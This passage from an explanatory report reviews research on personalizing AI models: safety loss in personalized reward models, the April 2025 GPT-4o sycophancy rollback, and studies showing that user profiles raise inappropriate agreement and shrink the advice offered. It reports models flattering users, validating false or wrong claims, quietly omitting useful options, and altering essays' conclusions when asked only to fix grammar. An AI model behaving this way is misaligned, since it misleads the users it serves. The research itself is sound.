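For the safety test, the researchers started with a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well, trained it further on users' preferences, and tested it again. The test, RewardBench, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. They reported results for three approaches, not all eight. The P-SOUPS results were the worst:

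| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Users' choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 51% |
| One pooled model | 70% | 58% | 49% |
| One model given each user's ID | 70% | 54% | 50% |
| A separate model for each user | 82% | 77% | 66% |

Most of the "personalization tax" that Dong and colleagues describe, a loss of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, seems to come from further training on preferences unrelated to safety, not from personalization itself. The pooled model lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning, while the separate models lost 10 and 7. On ordinary chat, the separate models dropped by 20 points and the pooled model by 31. The pooled model also lost more than the separate ones on Personal-LLM, and on the Reddit summaries the separate models lost nothing on safety or reasoning.

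Contradictory data probably explain why the pooled model did worst. The P-SOUPS users disagree by design, so their combined choices push the model in opposite directions from one comparison to the next. This erodes the model's earlier judgment and teaches it nothing useful, as its 49% accuracy suggests. The model that received user IDs could in principle have separated the users, but it failed to and suffered much the same damage. A single user's choices are at least consistent, but they concern expertise and style, and nothing in them rewards the model for keeping its safety judgment.

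That diagnosis suggests developers could prevent the losses by splitting the reward into a shared part for safety and accuracy and a personal part for the rest, a design Gârbacea also describes. Dong and colleagues didn't test this. They also tested only reward models and didn't train chatbots on the scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much more often a personalized chatbot would help with something dangerous.

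The results give mixed support to Gârbacea's claim that personalization leaves no user worse off than pooling does. Separate models beat the pooled one on safety in all three datasets, but they were not consistently better at predicting individual users' choices. One of the eight simulated users in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only a third of the time. The pooled model predicted 35% of that user's choices, and a separate model predicted 71%. But separate models did worse than the pooled one for two other users, by 2 and 5 points, and a method called group preference optimization lowered accuracy for one user by 36 points. The P-RLHF reward model left none of the eight worse off, although it raised accuracy for the minority user only to 57%. So some methods can deliver what Gârbacea claims, at least for simulated users with plenty of data, but others make some users worse off. These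 figures don't measure effects on people who never use the model, such as the victim of a scam it helped to write.

### Limits bring back the collective choice

A limit that applies to every user imposes some people's preferences on everyone else, which is the problem advocates meant personalization to solve. Somebody has to decide what counts as hate speech, a false claim or a serious harm, and people who disagree with the decision are still bound by it. Kirk and colleagues say that content already illegal belongs in the first tier, but admit that they haven't worked out where other restrictions belong.

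The best reply is that a narrow collective choice is easier to justify than a broad one. The harm to victims is a reason to ban helping with fraud, but there is no comparable reason to give everyone blunt answers because 60% of raters like them. A short list of limits can also cover only matters on which people largely agree. If 95% of people support each of three unrelated limits, about 86% support all three, compared with about 22% for three unrelated preferences with 60% support each. This advantage shrinks as the list grows, since only about 36% of users would support all of 20 such limits.

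OpenAI uses a similar argument against giving its models too much discretion. *Our approach to the Model Spec* warns that if the company trained them to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI still makes some moral judgments when it writes root-level rules, but it has fewer decisions to defend.

A short list can still contain the questions people care about most. A rule on how a model discusses abortion or blasphemy may matter more to a user than all the style settings combined, and there is no 95% agreement on either topic. Leaving such questions to the law doesn't always help, because some governments outlaw criticism of themselves, and a first tier built on national law alone would make their censorship a fixed limit. Kirk and colleagues also appeal to international human rights frameworks, but a company whose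 local obligations conflict with those frameworks still has to choose between them.

People who can't agree on what a limit should be may still accept the way it was set. Gârbacea proposes open deliberation and a way to challenge the result, as legal systems have. OpenAI took a step toward this when it used public input to revise the Spec in September 2025, though it kept the final say. Users who dislike one provider's limits can also switch to another, since one might allow "anti-woke" jokes and another only centrist politics. But anyone with enough skill and computing power can remove the limits from an openly available model. Strict rules in mainstream products therefore constrain ordinary users more than determined offenders, which is another reason to keep the list of limits short.

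## Whether personalization makes models flatter users and narrow their views

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it within days. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

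OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test and trial results and launched it anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor way to catch a fault that users like. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there was no evidence of a broad effect.

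Critics of personalization can cite the episode as a warning, since training a model to please one person makes that person's approval the target. Advocates can reply that this was aggregated alignment, because OpenAI pooled the feedback and served one default to 500 million people a week, including those who hated being flattered. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised a choice of personalities. The incident can't settle the argument, because nobody compared the same model with and without information about its user. Several later experiments have made that comparison.

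### What a user profile changes

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) recruited 38 American students who used a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without the students' chat history. They adapted the conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only cases in which its users had said yes. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

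The researchers supplied the history either as the full chats or as a memory profile distilled from them:

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with the user's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
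| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Some of the increase in sycophancy didn't depend on information about the user. When the researchers filled the prompt with unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, sycophancy still rose by 9 points for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini, about as much as with the user's own chats. It also didn't matter how accurately a model had understood the user's personality. The memory profiles, unlike the chats, came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction increased sycophancy more than the information in the profiles did. If so, companies could reduce the problem by rewording a prompt. The researchers couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots, which may work differently from their own.

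In all ten conflicts, agreeing with the user was probably wrong. In ordinary use, though, a model should often agree. If the would-be baker says her rent will be $4,000 a month and her lease confirms it, the model is right to agree. But it should correct her if she says that new bakeries nearly always make money in their first month. A test that only counted agreement would score agreeing with either claim the same.

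In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a test based on this distinction. They generated 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular invented user, and labeled the claims in advance as false, contested or impossible to verify. A language model then sorts each answer into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags inappropriate agreement only when the answer fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. Its judgments matched those of the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 examples.

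Placing the matching user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so personal details alone do not explain the increase. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the increase over the baseline shrank to 2.4 points.

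Models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement. Even without a profile, they did so for 34% of these users' messages, compared with 14% of messages from users who seemed most open to disagreement.

The Meta result seems to conflict with the finding that understanding the user didn't matter. This is probably because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message for a particular persona, so the matching profile showed what that person hoped to hear, while the students' profiles had little to do with the ten conflicts. A profile may therefore increase sycophancy because it reveals which answer would please the user and because it comes with an instruction to tailor the answer.

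### Warmer answers and shorter lists

A third experiment gave models a profile without telling them how to use it. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence in LLMs*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on the same kind of Reddit conflict and had another model compare the answers written with and without an invented profile. The personalized answer was more emotionally validating in 64% of pairs, but it was no more or less likely to hold the user responsible. That fits the suspicion about instructions, although the models and scoring method also differed.

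On open-ended requests for advice, the personalized answers were again warmer, but they accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 27% of pairs (50% would mean no difference). Warmth is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy. A model that has information about a person can use it to question how that person sees the problem. For example, it might tell the baker that leaving a secure job is frightening and also that her figures don't add up.

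The models behaved differently as debating partners. After being told "I strongly disagree with your argument," they were more open to the user's position with a profile than without one in 73% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the models' role, because an adviser is supposed to diagnose problems while a peer is supposed to get along. They also ran ten-round debates, with only one model. A profile alone didn't make it abandon its position more often, but a profile combined with rebuttals that included the opponent's personal experiences did. The model may have treated those experiences as new evidence.

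A model can also narrow a user's choices without agreeing with anything false. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this with the PRISK test in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They collected about 20 possible suggestions for each of 100 advice questions, then marked which would be useful to each of 50 invented users. The 13 models mentioned 71% to 87% of the useful suggestions without a user profile, but only 34% to 53% with one. The omitted suggestions depended partly on the user's gender, age and health. However, in a regression on 800 answers in the same paper, the estimated effect of a profile was only 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

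A shorter list is sometimes what the user wants, as with the baker who asked for a two-sentence verdict. It does harm when she would have chosen the missing option, such as selling at a weekend market first, and never learns that the model left it out. Wang and colleagues tried making the model consider whether it needed the personal information before answering. This largely stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from adding irrelevant personal details to its answers, but did much less to restore the missing suggestions. With both a profile and stored memories, GPT-5.4-mini gave 45% of the useful ones, up from 39% but far below the 87% it gave with no personal information.

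Memory systems contribute to the problem by retrieving memories when they shouldn't. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, found that these systems retrieved memories even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. The models then gave each word of memory more than twice as much weight as each word of the question. Their test covers irrelevant references, repetition and sycophancy, and adding memory lowered scores on it by 26% to 61%. The more elaborate systems generally did worse than simple lookup.

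### From mirrored opinions to changed minds

An echo chamber forms only if the model reflects the user's opinions and this affects what the user thinks. Researchers have much better evidence for the first than for the second.

Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain a possible US policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's chat history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. Chat history alone made no significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it could infer nothing. Although the students hadn't set out to reveal their politics and most of their messages were about other things, GPT 4.1 Mini described the views of 71% of them at least somewhat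 accurately.

Profiles that state a preference outright have a stronger effect. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a profile, about 95% of the answers they tested reversed too. Neither experiment measured whether people's opinions changed.

Concern about echo chambers in chatbots predates these studies. According to Jain and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues reported in 2024 that people searched more selectively when they used a language model for political information, and called the result a "generative echo chamber". Models and memory features have changed considerably since then, and people can search more selectively without changing their opinions.

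Among newer studies, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing both flattery and the narrowing of views. The researchers assigned 266 people to debate a GPT-4o chatbot that took the opposite side, to debate one that also had their personal details and opinions, or to read a static argument. On a five-point scale, people's opinions moved by 0.75 points after the static argument, 0.87 after the ordinary chatbot and 0.93 after the personalized one. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The chatbots conceded more than the people did, shifting by 1.19 points without personal details and 1.48 with them.

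Jiang and colleagues say personalization amplified the shifts on both sides, but the evidence for that is weak. Even the difference between the two chatbots is only about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for significance. The study also measured how far people's views moved regardless of direction, so it counts someone who became more extreme the same as someone who switched to the other side. And a chatbot assigned to argue against its user is unlikely to create an echo chamber.

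Experiments with deliberately agreeable chatbots show more of an effect. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. The researchers instructed some chatbots to validate the user, and participants who talked to those chatbots became more extreme in their attitudes and more confident. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* adds that participants enjoyed the conversations because of the validation.

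The effect extends to personal disputes. In experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that a single conversation with a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants also trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

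Together, the two bodies of research make a plausible case for harm. But these experiments used chatbots that were agreeable throughout, whereas the Meta study found that a profile led to about seven more inappropriate agreements per hundred messages. One conversation with a typical personalized model should therefore have a much smaller effect. That effect could build up over a year of daily use, or users could learn to discount the praise. The experiments were too short to show which happens.

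Ordinary chatbots don't seem to push political camps apart. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations with six models to earlier events where citizens deliberated on the same questions. The gap between Democrats and Republicans didn't change significantly after the conversations with models, but it shrank after people deliberated with each other.

### Shared models narrow opinion too

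Gârbacea's evidence that shared models also distort public argument comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who had the model write much of the text than among people with no access to it.

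The 69% figure is a relative increase, not a rise of 69 percentage points. The comparison also has a serious weakness, because the researchers assigned access to the model at random but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may be the most willing to let a model write the essay. Participants who used it only for information or advice wrote essays similar to those of people without access. The study also classified essays rather than participants' opinions, so someone with a firm opinion may have written a neutral essay.

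A second experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had models from three companies revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' revisions were small and varied in direction, while the models made larger changes that mostly moved the essays toward support for self-driving cars. Sometimes a model changed a student's conclusion when asked only to correct the grammar.

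*How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) reviews other controlled experiments with similar results. Writing with a shared model made different people's essays more alike, and ideas from a model improved individual stories but made the stories more similar to each other.

Shared and personalized models can both narrow opinion, but in different ways. Suppose there are ten reasonable answers to a question, and a model gives each user three. If a shared model gives everyone the same three, nobody hears the other seven. A personalized model might give all ten across the population, but each user still hears only the three that suit them. Personalization could thus preserve variety in a society without widening anyone's views. It could also leave each person with fewer options than a shared model would, as PRISK found. Overton pluralism addresses both problems but makes answers longer.

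### Training on one person's approval

Jain et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. personalized models by putting profiles or chat histories in the prompt. Neither group tested a model trained by personalized RLHF, in which a user's own choices determine the reward. The effect of such training depends on how much people reward flattery, which the Meta researchers also examined in three preference datasets.

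People favored the more agreeable answer only slightly. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of answers, voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. The rest were ties. In Community Alignment, which drew raters from five countries to study differences in values, the figures were 16% and 14%. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was warranted. However, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored agreeable answers when a user's moral claim was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

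A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the Chatbot Arena votes favor the more agreeable answer by 59 to 41. If two answers differ only in agreeableness, the starting model is equally likely to give either, and β is 0.1, the formula from the bakery example gives the trained model about a 97% probability of choosing the agreeable one. For Community Alignment, the probability is about 73%. Real answers differ in many other ways, and developers also reward accuracy, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict a chatbot's behavior.

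Personalized RLHF would apply the same sharpening to each user's preferences separately. Someone who picks the validating answer four times in five would nearly always get validation, and someone who picks the correction four times in five would nearly always be corrected. The second user would be better off than under a pooled reward that favored validation. But other people's ratings would no longer offset the first user's preference for validation, and that user may well be one of those who are closed to disagreement and already get the most unwarranted agreement.

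The closest evidence from training comes from a study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, though it involved no individual users. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an AI judge instructed to emphasize values such as supportiveness. The instructions for social harmony, for example, told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and values chosen at random gave mixed results. A direct test would train models on the choices of real individuals, test each model on claims whose validity is known, and report results separately for users who usually prefer to hear that they are right.
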